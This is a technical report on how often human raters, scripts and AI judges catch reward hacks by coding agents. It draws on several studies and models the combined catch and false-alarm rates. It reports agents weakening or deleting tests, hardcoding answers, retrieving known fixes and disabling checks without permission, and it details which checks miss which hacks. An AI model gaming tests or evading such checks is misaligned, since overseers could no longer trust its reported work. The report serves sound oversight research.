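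Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts. They recognised it in 30 of these (86%), and in the other five they didn't realise what the evidence meant. This is a higher rate than in Hetzel's experiment, where people noticed about half of the failures visible in their own test output, but the functions here were short and their results easy to read.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions were correct. The share of silent defects resolved then rose from 10 of 36 (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%). People made extra checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of attempts, but the checks were better:

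| | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something relevant | 50% | 63% |
| Produced revealing evidence | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |

The increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence could be due to chance, but the increase in recognition probably isn't. After learning that a solution had failed, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because no group did the last three tasks without this feedback. Even so, telling raters which hacks they missed takes little effort and seems likely to help.

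Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and the mix of tasks differed. If the effect is real, raters could miss more hacks, since they may see dozens of sound changes between one hack and the next.

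### Skill, time and confidence

Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Self-rated skill made more difference here than years of experience did in the experiments on human code. But only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the figures for those groups could easily be off by 20 points. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a programme that recruits people because they use coding agents every day shouldn't expect them to be better at judging what agents produce.

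People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the gap must come from the time participants spent getting the code repaired after they recognised a defect. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, reviewers only had to report what they found, and total time didn't predict success. A very short review is a reasonable warning sign, but allowing twice as much time would not necessarily double the catch rate.

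Confidence was no guide at all. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect:

| | Resolved | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| First three tasks | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Last three tasks | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Kaufman and colleagues found much the same when programmers judged assertions. A rating programme therefore can't save money by sending only low-confidence verdicts to a second person, because most misses would never reach that person.

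Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work gave more useful answers. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Some may have felt thorough because they had found something. The ratings also didn't show which people were more careful, since people used the scale differently. A programme that asks this question should compare each answer with the same rater's usual answer.

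The researchers also recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measures reliably distinguished success from failure. Typing was a better indicator. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, though the records can't confirm that. A programme that judges raters by visible activity could therefore reward those who miss more defects.

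### How silent defects compare with hardcoded outputs

Code with a silent defect or a hardcoded output passes the checks but fails elsewhere. Rerunning the supplied example won't reveal either problem, but a reviewer can look for both by trying an input that the checks don't use.

This makes it possible to estimate how participants would have done if the agent had returned stored answers instead. The people who made no extra check or only a generic one would have seen nothing wrong, unless they noticed the stored answers while reading. The 40 relevant checks would probably have exposed the hack, because a function that contains only stored answers fails on almost any new input. If people recognised the wrong results as often as they did in the experiment, the catch rate would be

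40/71 × 30/35 = 48%

The same calculation gives 37% for the first three tasks (18/36 × 11/15) and 60% for the last three (22/35 × 19/20). These numbers agree well with the first guess, based on an experiment on security flaws, that raters who know what to look for catch 50% of hardcoded outputs. But the calculation assumes that every relevant check used a new input, which makes the numbers too high. It also assumes that nobody spotted the stored answers by eye, which makes them too low.

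Hardcoded outputs could be easier to catch than the booking defect, mainly because a reviewer might spot them by eye. A table of stored answers can look odd before anyone runs the code, whereas the booking defect is one wrong comparison in ordinary code. However, testing a new input won't expose the stored answers if the code also contains a correct general solution.

The participants also had advantages that many raters lack. They had requested the function themselves, had its requirements in front of them and could run it. Someone who sees only a diff has to work out what the code does by reading it. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about test edits, because participants never saw the checks, let alone a version the agent had altered.

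### Code from a model trained to pass simple tests

The researchers chose the silent defects themselves. In an older experiment, training determined which mistakes were left in the code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually using an automatic score in place of people's judgments. The experiment had two parts, programming and answering questions about long texts.

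For the programming part, the team first watched people judge short programs. These people mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the team rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than the program's correctness did (0.49).

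Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which version had written each one. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers determined whether each program was actually correct by running a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

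| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Catch rate | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Wen and colleagues call the second row the false positive rate because they treat approval as the positive verdict. For raters, this is the miss rate, so the catch rate is 100% minus this rate.

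Both catch rates somewhat overstate how well people catch defects. Students judged programs on a five-point scale, and "unsure" counted as not approving, so some of the catches came from students who were only unsure. The researchers had hired 20 people and kept the ten who passed a trial period, removing those who cheated or were careless. Most of the sample also came from a set balanced between correct and incorrect programs, so students had good reason to be suspicious.

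The false alarm rate must have been high as well. The model solved about 35% of the problems before training, and the share of wrong verdicts combines approvals of wrong programs with rejections of correct ones. That implies a false alarm rate of roughly

(31.3 − 0.65 × 29.6) / 0.35 = 34%

This is approximate because Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong programs only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

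The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the difference came from the code, not from less effort. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, and one that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so students relied more on testing and less on reading. When the team trained a model to pass all the tests instead of the two easiest, correctness improved and people approved far fewer wrong programs than after training on the easy tests.

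Researchers trying to extend this work later found serious faults in how the team had trained its models. The worst were in the question-answering experiment, where the training code cut off the long texts so early that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the automatic judge wasn't given any of the text. After the researchers fixed these faults in one version of the experiment, training made the model more accurate, and the original effect disappeared.

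The critics' objections to the programming part were milder. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which removed the end of about 30% of them, and also limited program length. The critics thought this could explain some of the result, but they would have been somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human judgements.

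The original team replied that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs might face the same limits. The team had withheld the texts from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. It also argued that whether a model's misleading behaviour counts as unintended is a matter of degree.

The critics have the stronger argument about training. A model that often gets only part of the problem is a poor guide to ordinary training, so the result gives little reason to expect that ordinary training would lower raters' catch rate by 18 points. But these faults don't affect how the students' verdicts were scored, because the students judged real programs and the full set of tests determined who was right. Whatever made the two sets of programs different, the same ten students, with the same time and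 the same problems, caught 70% of the wrong programs in one set and 52% in the other.

A catch rate is specific to a combination of raters and code. A programme that uses its raters' verdicts to train an agent should measure their catch rate again afterwards, because training may remove only the mistakes they notice. The model in this experiment had only 7 billion parameters and wrote short solutions to puzzles, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

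### Comparison with the starting range

The results for people judging AI-written code are:

| Study | What people had to catch | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, before feedback | silent defects | 33% | unknown |
| Same, after feedback | silent defects | 57% | unknown |
| Wen and colleagues, before training | wrong programs | 70% | about 34% |
| Same, after training | wrong programs | 52% | unknown |
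| Kaufman and colleagues | wrong assertions | 49% | 26% |

The percentages for silent defects include people who recognised a defect but did not repair it. They also include the two defects that people resolved without a targeted check.

Four of the five catch rates fall within the starting range, and three are within seven points of 50%. The fifth, 70%, comes from programs that often failed the first test a student tried. An agent that runs the visible tests and fixes the defects they reveal would rarely submit code like that. Nothing in these results suggests that people are much worse at judging an AI system's code than a colleague's, at least when the code is short.

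This agreement supports the estimate less than it appears to. All these experiments used small pieces of code, and people spent two to ten minutes on each. Defects were also common, with two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set containing one, counting those with visible failures. The false alarm rates of 26% and 34% would be unworkable if only one change in fifty contained a hack. With a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 30%, a rater who reviewed 1,000 changes containing 20 hacks would flag 10 hacks and 294 sound changes.

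The starting range can therefore stay at 30 to 60% for attentive raters who have the requirements and know that the code may be wrong. New raters will probably be near the lower end, because participants in the first half of the silent-defect experiment caught only a third of the defects even though they knew that the checks were incomplete. For raters who don't know that hacks are possible, these experiments don't justify raising the earlier planning figure of 10 to 20% for weakened assertions and hardcoded outputs.

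### How often anyone reviews an agent's code

A catch rate applies only to changes that somebody reads. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes, that AI agents submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. About 61% received no review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of the agents' pull requests. If they caught half of the defects in those, and nobody else looked at the rest, human review would catch 8% of the defects overall.

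It would be wrong to conclude that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the pattern was:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human reviewers only | 6% | 17% |

People were about equally likely to review both kinds. Much of the gap between these projects and the full sample comes from the remaining projects, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no review.

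Human reviewers did write different kinds of comments on agents' changes. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's changes. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as human review, but that category includes remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded human review may not have involved much reading. The counts also leave out anyone who read a change without leaving a record.

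A rating programme avoids the first problem by assigning every change in its sample to a person. But an organisation has to multiply its raters' catch rate by the share of changes that a person reads before applying that rate to all the agent code it uses.

### People judging reward hacks

In two studies, people judged reward hacks, including test edits, and agreed closely on which cases were hacks. Neither study measured how many hacks a rater would catch in ordinary work.

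Three engineers vetted the AI-written records in TRACE, the benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues. Each had at least two years of industry experience and earned $20 an hour, so they may resemble the people a rating programme would hire. They read whole conversations, averaging about 26 messages, and accepted about 81% of them.

The engineers agreed slightly better on the type of hack (a kappa of 0.820) than on whether a record contained one (0.776). If about half of the records they judged contained hacks, a kappa of 0.776 means two engineers gave the same answer about 89% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right about 94% of the time. That would be excellent for a rater, but agreement can't reveal hacks that all three missed. The engineers were also looking specifically for hacks and had a list of categories.

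The benchmark's results include a score for people alongside those for AI models, and the paper describes people as strong both on hacks that show in the structure of the code and on those that require understanding the purpose of the task. Like the models' scores, it is an F1 score and not a catch rate. The paper averages it over hacks and clean records, so very different raters can get the same one. On the benchmark's 268 records with hacks and 249 clean ones:

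| | Hacks caught | Clean records flagged | Averaged F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rater | 134 of 268 (50%) | 0 of 249 | 0.73 |
| Suspicious rater | 241 of 268 (90%) | 109 of 249 (44%) | 0.73 |

Converting the human score into a catch rate requires the false alarm rate. Even then, the catch rate would probably be too high, because human annotators supplied the correct answers.

The hacks in TRACE were written on request, whereas Jiang and colleagues used hacks that a small AI model produced while trying to pass tests. In the part of their test set where the model could edit those tests, 98% of the hacks involved a test edit. An AI judge labelled most of the runs, and the researchers checked its work by having people label 305 runs without seeing its answers. The people agreed with the final labels on 97% of these runs (kappa 0.94).

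This shows that people can recognise real test edits when that is their whole task, but it doesn't give a catch rate for raters. The people in the audit had help from an AI model, knew exactly what they were looking for, and judged a sample that the researchers had selected to cover different kinds of run. For a rater, most of the difficulty is in getting as far as the test file, which someone with ten minutes and a long diff may never open.

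No published study appears to have measured how many real test edits raters catch under working conditions, with the usual time limit, mostly sound changes and no warning that a batch contains hacks. Researchers have examined many real hacks by hand, as Gabor and colleagues did for EvilGenie, but they did so to count how often agents cheat. They treated the human verdict as the correct answer, so they could not measure how often it was wrong. The estimate that raters catch 40% of weakened assertions when they read the tests first is therefore still based on a single experiment, which used ordinary bugs in tests written by people.

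## Adding a second rater, a script or an AI reviewer

A lone rater who catches 40% of weakened assertions misses the other 60%. A programme can have more people read each change, or give part of the work to a script or an AI system. How much each option adds depends on whether it catches the hacks that the rater misses.

### Why extra raters add less than expected

Suppose each rater catches a share p of the hacks, independently of the others. A hack gets past one rater with probability 1 − p, and past all n raters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share that at least one of them catches is therefore

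1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.4, three raters would catch 1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

This is too optimistic, because some hacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of catching each hack in one half and a 10% chance of catching each hack in the other half. Each rater still catches 40% on average. Three raters catch 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of the easy hacks but only 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the hard ones, or 62% overall.

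| Raters | All hacks equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |

Two or three raters catch nearly all the easy hacks. The ones they miss are mostly hard, and another rater will probably miss them too. For two raters, the formula overestimates the combined catch rate by exactly the variance in catch rate across hacks. Here the standard deviation is 0.3, so the overestimate is 0.3² = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

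In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people resolved between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. Applying the formula to the overall average of 40% gives 63% for two people and 78% for three, but applying it to each task separately and averaging the results gives 59% and 70%. Some of the spread between tasks is luck, so the real loss may be smaller. It will be larger if raters share a bad habit, such as never opening the test files, because adding more of them then won't catch any more test edits.

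False alarms also add up. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, three independent raters together flag 27%. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to 3%, but it also cuts the catch rate to 35% when all hacks are equally hard, which is worse than one rater alone. In the mixed case, a majority vote catches 41% of hacks overall and only 3% of the hard ones. Letting any single flag trigger a closer look is better.

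### One, two or four reviewers

The best evidence from real work comes from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), which compared teams of one, two and four reviewers across 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies. Reviewers were assigned to each piece of code at random. How the inspections were organised had no significant effect overall, but lone reviewers found fewer defects per line than teams of two, which did as well as teams of four.

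The result for lone reviewers comes from only seven inspections, because the researchers dropped that arrangement as ineffective. Those inspections came early in the project, when reviewers were generally finding more defects, so lone reviewers probably looked more effective than they were.

If each reviewer catches 40% of defects, the formula predicts that two people will catch 64% and four will catch 87%, so the larger teams should have found about a third more defects. The experiment may not have detected a gain of that size, because it had 26 inspections by two people and 13 by four, and the pieces of code differed greatly.

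The researchers also looked for reasons why the larger teams did no better. Their members prepared just as well individually. Reviewers seldom found the same defects, and in the typical inspection they had none in common. This is weak evidence for adding people, because a typical piece of code had 300 lines and yielded only three or four defects, so two reviewers would rarely find the same one anyway. In meetings, however, teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues their members brought than smaller teams did. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those issues were real defects.

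A rating programme can avoid this loss by keeping every flag instead of asking a group to agree. Even so, the formula and the Lucent results suggest that adding a second rater helps more than adding a third or fourth.

### Whether raters should meet

Researchers disagree about what share of the defects found in an inspection are first found at the meeting. Votta put it at about 5%, Humphrey at about 25%, and Porter and colleagues at 30%. If two raters working separately have caught 55% of the hacks, a meeting would raise that to 58% using Votta's figure (55 / 0.95) or 79% using Porter's (55 / 0.70), provided it discarded no correct flags.

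Votta studied inspections of designs, which had larger teams and may have had more careful preparation. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (1995), McCarthy, Porter and colleagues offered another explanation after surveying developers and rereading notes from the code inspections. Inspectors found many new defects at meetings when particular people attended. Some developers searched for defects while preparing, but others only familiarised themselves with the code and searched at the meeting.

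The notes covered 40% of the inspections well enough to show how people made these discoveries. Only 30% of the new defects came up during or just after a visible group discussion. Many of the others may simply have come from looking at the code again. McCarthy and colleagues began an experiment to compare meetings with a second solo reading, but its first run, with 21 graduate students, was too small for conclusions. (They also give Votta's sample as 20 inspections, whereas the later Lucent paper gives 50, so the 5% needs some caution.)

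Meetings can also cause defects to go unreported. In an earlier experiment with students, teams found about as few new defects in meetings as Votta reported, and these gains were offset by defects that members had noticed beforehand but the team never reported. A programme should therefore have raters record their verdicts separately and discuss only the changes they disagree on. The time regular meetings would take is probably better spent on another independent reading.

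### What a script can settle

Paying a person to notice that a test file changed is wasteful, because a script can do it. The script can compare the test files before and after the agent's work and list every deleted file, every removed or altered line, and every new marker that makes the test runner skip a test. It can also compare the names of the tests that ran before and after, to find tests that stopped running for any other reason. The script finds all these changes in the files it covers, but it can't determine whether they were justified.

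A script can leave reviewers with many false alarms to sort through. For *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent and used a script to search the records of its work for suspicious actions, such as editing test files or inspecting earlier versions of the project. The script flagged 21.3% of the runs. Three AI judges then voted on the flagged runs and confirmed attempted hacks in 2.5%. If both figures are shares of all runs, as the rates for individual training rounds suggest, about 12% of the flags were correct, and a person checking them all would go through seven or eight false alarms for every hack.

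Before scoring an agent's work, Kim and colleagues' system also restored any of the scoring tests that the agent had overwritten. Weakening one of these tests was the most common kind of attempted hack, and none of the attempts produced a passing score. In the discount example, the restored test would check for a discount of 10 and the code would return 0, so the fault would appear without anyone reading the diff.

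Restoring the tests can make a correct solution fail, because some tasks require new behaviour that the old tests don't allow. The old tests can also be wrong, as they were in Gomez's experiment, where most test edits accompanied correct solutions. When a restored test fails, a person should compare the test with the task. The programme should also keep the script's list of edits, because restoring the tests removes the effect of a hack but doesn't record that the agent tried one.

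Comparing test files won't reveal hardcoded outputs in the program itself, so Gomez used separate methods to detect the two hacks. These methods draw on different evidence and can give conflicting results for the same run.

### Held-out tests and AI judges

Held-out tests are the natural check for hardcoded outputs because they use new inputs. Gabor and colleagues used their EvilGenie benchmark to compare these tests with AI judges and a tool that detects test edits, and they reviewed the flagged cases themselves. In nine of the benchmark's 154 programming contest problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

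Three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, and three were partial solutions that worked only for certain kinds of input. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test. A programme could therefore treat a single failure as weaker evidence than several.

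Held-out tests also missed some hacks. Most of Claude Code's attempts to hardcode answers on the ordinary problems covered so few cases that the code failed even the visible tests, so a filter applied only to passing solutions would skip them. On the nine faulty problems, one hack from each agent passed every test, including the held-out ones. Gemini CLI also removed the time limit from the test script but submitted a correct solution, so testing the solution could not have revealed the edit.

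The edit detector did catch it. Its other flags were for five or six cases (the paper gives both numbers) where Gemini deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed.

The AI judges received the problem statement and the final solution. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 hacks by Codex and Claude Code and wrongly flagged 3 of their 296 other solutions, a catch rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 didn't receive the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an honest mistake.

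| Check | Hacks it missed | Work it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | hardcoding that failed the visible tests, and a test edit with correct code | slow solutions and an overlooked case |
| Edit detector | hardcoded outputs | test scripts deleted after a successful run |
| GPT-5 as judge | solutions fitted to an incorrect test | solutions that calculated the answer but stored the number of decimals the tests demanded |

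Gabor and colleagues found the judges so effective that held-out tests added little, and dropped the tests from later runs. But 12 hacks is a small sample, and the true number may be higher. Contest solutions are also short. On longer tasks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the same miss rate of 17% but a false alarm rate of 4.6%. In 1,000 changes with 20 hacks, that would mean 45 false alarms instead of 10. AI judges also did worse on real software projects in ImpossibleBench, and one missed many of the hacks in TRACE.

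These judges couldn't have caught an edit to the tests, because they saw only the solution. A programme should give its AI judge the task, the full diff including the tests, and the record of the agent's steps.

### How well AI reviewers find ordinary bugs

An AI system can also review a whole change, as a colleague would. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well AI reviewers do this using CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the project and run its code, but they weren't told that a bug was present. A bug counted as caught if it appeared among a reviewer's five most serious comments.

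The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, including 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, caught 47.7% overall, so a programme should expect any such figure to become outdated quickly.

The 71.9% isn't directly comparable with the starting range for one person, though it looks better. CRBugBench contains only bugs that someone eventually noticed. Every change in it had a bug, so it also gives no false alarm rate. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a programme that treated any comment as a flag would probably flag nearly everything.

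Between them, people and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs. (The people's share is 50% because of how the researchers built the benchmark, so it isn't a measured human catch rate.) If the AI reviewer's catches were independent of the people's, the total would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.281 = 86%. The actual total is slightly lower, which fits the problem with the formula for several raters: bugs that are easy for people tend to be easy for the AI reviewer too.

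AI reviewers also struggled with large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and bugs that weren't visible in the diff. On two private repositories at a large company, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

The leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a few cases, they were misled by what the code's author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do. An agent's explanation of a hack could mislead an AI judge in the same way, so it makes sense to run the judge without that explanation.

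Adding more AI reviewers helped less than the formula for independent raters predicts. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change five times and another agent merge the results. The catch rate rose from 57% to 62%, at more than five times the cost. Five independent reviewers would have caught 99% between them. The merging step and the limit of five comments explain some of the gap, but copies of one model probably also miss many of the same bugs. Three different models caught 60%, no better than the 61% caught by three copies of one model. Asking a single reviewer for a more comprehensive list raised the catch rate to 63% and cost slightly less than the ordinary review.

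A newer study, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found much lower catch rates. The best AI reviewers caught about a third of 174 known defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, caught 8.1%. The study used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, in simpler set-ups, so it doesn't contradict the CRBugBench results, but it does show how much the choice of system matters. AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, so a programme can't assume that a tool that makes useful comments also catches most defects. Neither benchmark measured how well AI reviewers catch reward hacks.

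### What AI comments do to a human reviewer

If a rater catches half of the defects and an AI reviewer catches 42%, together they should catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 71%, assuming their misses are independent. Tufano and colleagues tested a pairing with nearly the same rates. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed small programs with planted problems. They did some reviews alone and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4.

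Participants working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from the AI review also reported a median of 50%, but the AI review had already given them 42% on average, so they added very little of their own. Each condition had only 24 reviews, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit, but the estimated effect was practically zero.

The AI review seems to have directed the reviewers' attention. Those who started from it kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Reviewers working alone varied more in where they looked, and together commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the AI-assisted group. The AI-assisted reviews contained more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

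The help didn't save time either. Reviews averaged 42 minutes without it and 56 minutes with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants also weren't noticeably more confident with the help.

In a third condition, the researchers listed every planted problem themselves and presented the list as AI-generated. Participants usually kept the whole list. A rater with an excellent AI reviewer may therefore do very well, but mainly by accepting what it reports. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would leave fewer problems for the rater to find. It would still miss some, and a rater who looks only at the code it flags would miss them too. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own, which takes no extra work and makes their findings more independent of the AI's.

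OpenAI had already tried AI help for its own paid raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models called CriticGPT to critique AI-written code. The models caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

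Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. People also added few catches to the AI's in the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews. Having people remove false alarms is valuable when hacks are rare and most flags are wrong.

### Dividing the work

These results suggest running the cheap checks on every change and sending people only the questions that those checks can't answer:

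| Question | Cheap check | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent remove, alter or skip a test? | a script that compares the test files and the tests that ran | whether the task justified each change, with the old and new lines side by side |
| Does the code do what the original tests required? | a run with the original tests restored | whether a test that fails is out of date or wrong |
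| Does the code contain stored answers? | held-out tests and an AI judge | whether a flagged solution works on an input that the person chooses |
| What did all the checks miss? | none | whether a random sample of unflagged changes contains hacks |

When an AI judge flags a change as a hack, the flag should stand unless a rater can show why the change is sound, for instance by running the code on new inputs or pointing to the sentence in the task that required the new test. If raters had to confirm each flag instead, and the judge flagged 83% of hardcoded outputs but raters recognised only half of those, the two steps together would catch 0.83 × 0.5 = 42%. Raters will still clear some hacks by mistake, but they will have to give a reason that someone else can check.

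Raters who read the whole change should still follow the order that Tufano and colleagues recommend, giving their own verdict before they see the AI judge's comments and then revising it if they wish. The programme should keep the original and final verdicts, because the difference between them shows how much the rater and the AI judge each contribute.

This could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose the script lists altered tests in 200 of 1,000 changes, close to the share of runs that Kim and colleagues' script flagged, and the other checks flag another 50. If reviewers also check a random sample of 50 from the remaining 750, they examine 300 changes instead of 1,000. Reviewers who had 20 minutes for each of the 1,000 changes would then have 67 minutes for each of the 300. Many will need far less, since programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment took about two minutes to judge an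 assertion.

The random sample of 50 unflagged changes is worth keeping even though raters will find almost nothing in it, because it is the programme's only evidence about hacks that no check flags. If raters find one hack in the sample, that would suggest about 15 among all 750 unflagged changes, or 30 if raters catch only half of the hacks they read.

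## Calculating the expected catch rate and testing it with planted hacks

When raters find one hack in a sample of unflagged changes, the likely number that escaped depends on the raters' catch rate. A new programme has no data on that rate, but it can estimate it by adjusting the starting range for its own conditions, then replace that estimate with a measured rate.

### A worked estimate

A hypothetical company's agents make 1,000 changes a month, averaging 200 lines each. Each change gets one rater, who has 20 minutes to read it. The raters are experienced contractors who don't know the codebase and have seen only a few reward hacks. They get the task, the full diff and the seven-line instruction, and their tool shows the test files first. They have no script or AI judge to help them.

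| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting catch rate | 30% | 50% | 60% | measured, on ordinary defects |
| Size and speed | × 0.67 | × 0.85 | × 1 | judged |
| Raters | × 0.8 | × 0.9 | × 1 | judged |
| Instructions | × 0.8 | × 1 | × 1.1 | measured, on bugs in tests and security flaws |
| Expected catch rate | 13% | 38% | 66% | |

**Size and speed.** A rater who reads 200 lines in 20 minutes is reading 600 lines an hour, a little above the limit of 500 for the starting range. At a careful pace of about 400 lines an hour, the rater would get through only 133 of the lines, or 67%. The catch rate falls by a third if the hack is equally likely to be on any line and skimming the rest catches nothing. It doesn't fall if the rater always reads the relevant lines carefully.

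**Raters.** The reduction of up to a fifth is for raters' inexperience with reward hacks, not for any unfamiliarity with the codebase. Its size is a guess, because nobody has measured how much that inexperience lowers the catch rate.

**Instructions.** These factors stay close to 1 because the starting range already assumes that raters know what to look for. They are two earlier catch rates divided by 50%: the 40% for bugs in tests that people read first, and the 54% for people told to look for security flaws. If the company didn't tell raters what to look for, it should discard this calculation and plan for a catch rate of 10 to 20%.

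The middle estimate of the catch rate is close to 40%. The rate would be as low as 13% or as high as 66% only if every factor were at its worst or best. If the factors vary independently, a more likely range is 20 to 50%, which comes from taking the logarithm of each factor's ratio to its middle value, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back.

### How often agents hack

How many hacks raters will see depends on the task and on what the agent can access. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark built from real bugs that developers have already fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that examined 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on it. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. When the testers removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell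 from 87.1% to 73.0%. A rater reading the diff would see only a correct fix, so the 63% figure is of little use for estimating how often raters will see test edits or hardcoded outputs.

Hacking rates are much lower elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 6.5% of runs. Tighter controls, such as protecting the evaluation and limiting file access, cut this to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task completion rate. Exploits were rare in tasks of one or two steps but much more common in tasks of five. Kim and colleagues found confirmed hacking attempts in 2.5% of the training runs they checked.

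Longer programs also seem to offer more opportunities for hacking. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size. The gap isn't a hacking rate, but anyone moving a rating programme to longer tasks shouldn't assume that hacking will stay equally common.

The best figure for real use comes from an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions. An AI judge found that in 1.9% of them the agent had severely weakened a check on its own work without permission, for example by disabling tests or merging a change without the required review. Almost half of these cases came from one user, whose sessions had unusually explicit review rules. The count includes more than test edits, but it leaves out milder cases. A prevalence of 2% is therefore reasonable for planning, though a particular company's true rate could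 easily be several times higher or lower.

Prevalence also depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts hacks as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a solution that fails them hasn't exploited them. If agents make 1,000 attempts, 400 pass, and 20 of those are hacks, prevalence is 2% of attempts but 5% of passing solutions. A programme that sends only passing changes to raters should use the 5% figure.

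### Why most flags are wrong when hacks are rare

Suppose 2% of the company's 1,000 changes contain a hack, and its raters have a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Then

- 20 changes contain a hack, of which raters catch 8 and miss 12
- 980 changes are sound, of which raters wrongly flag 49
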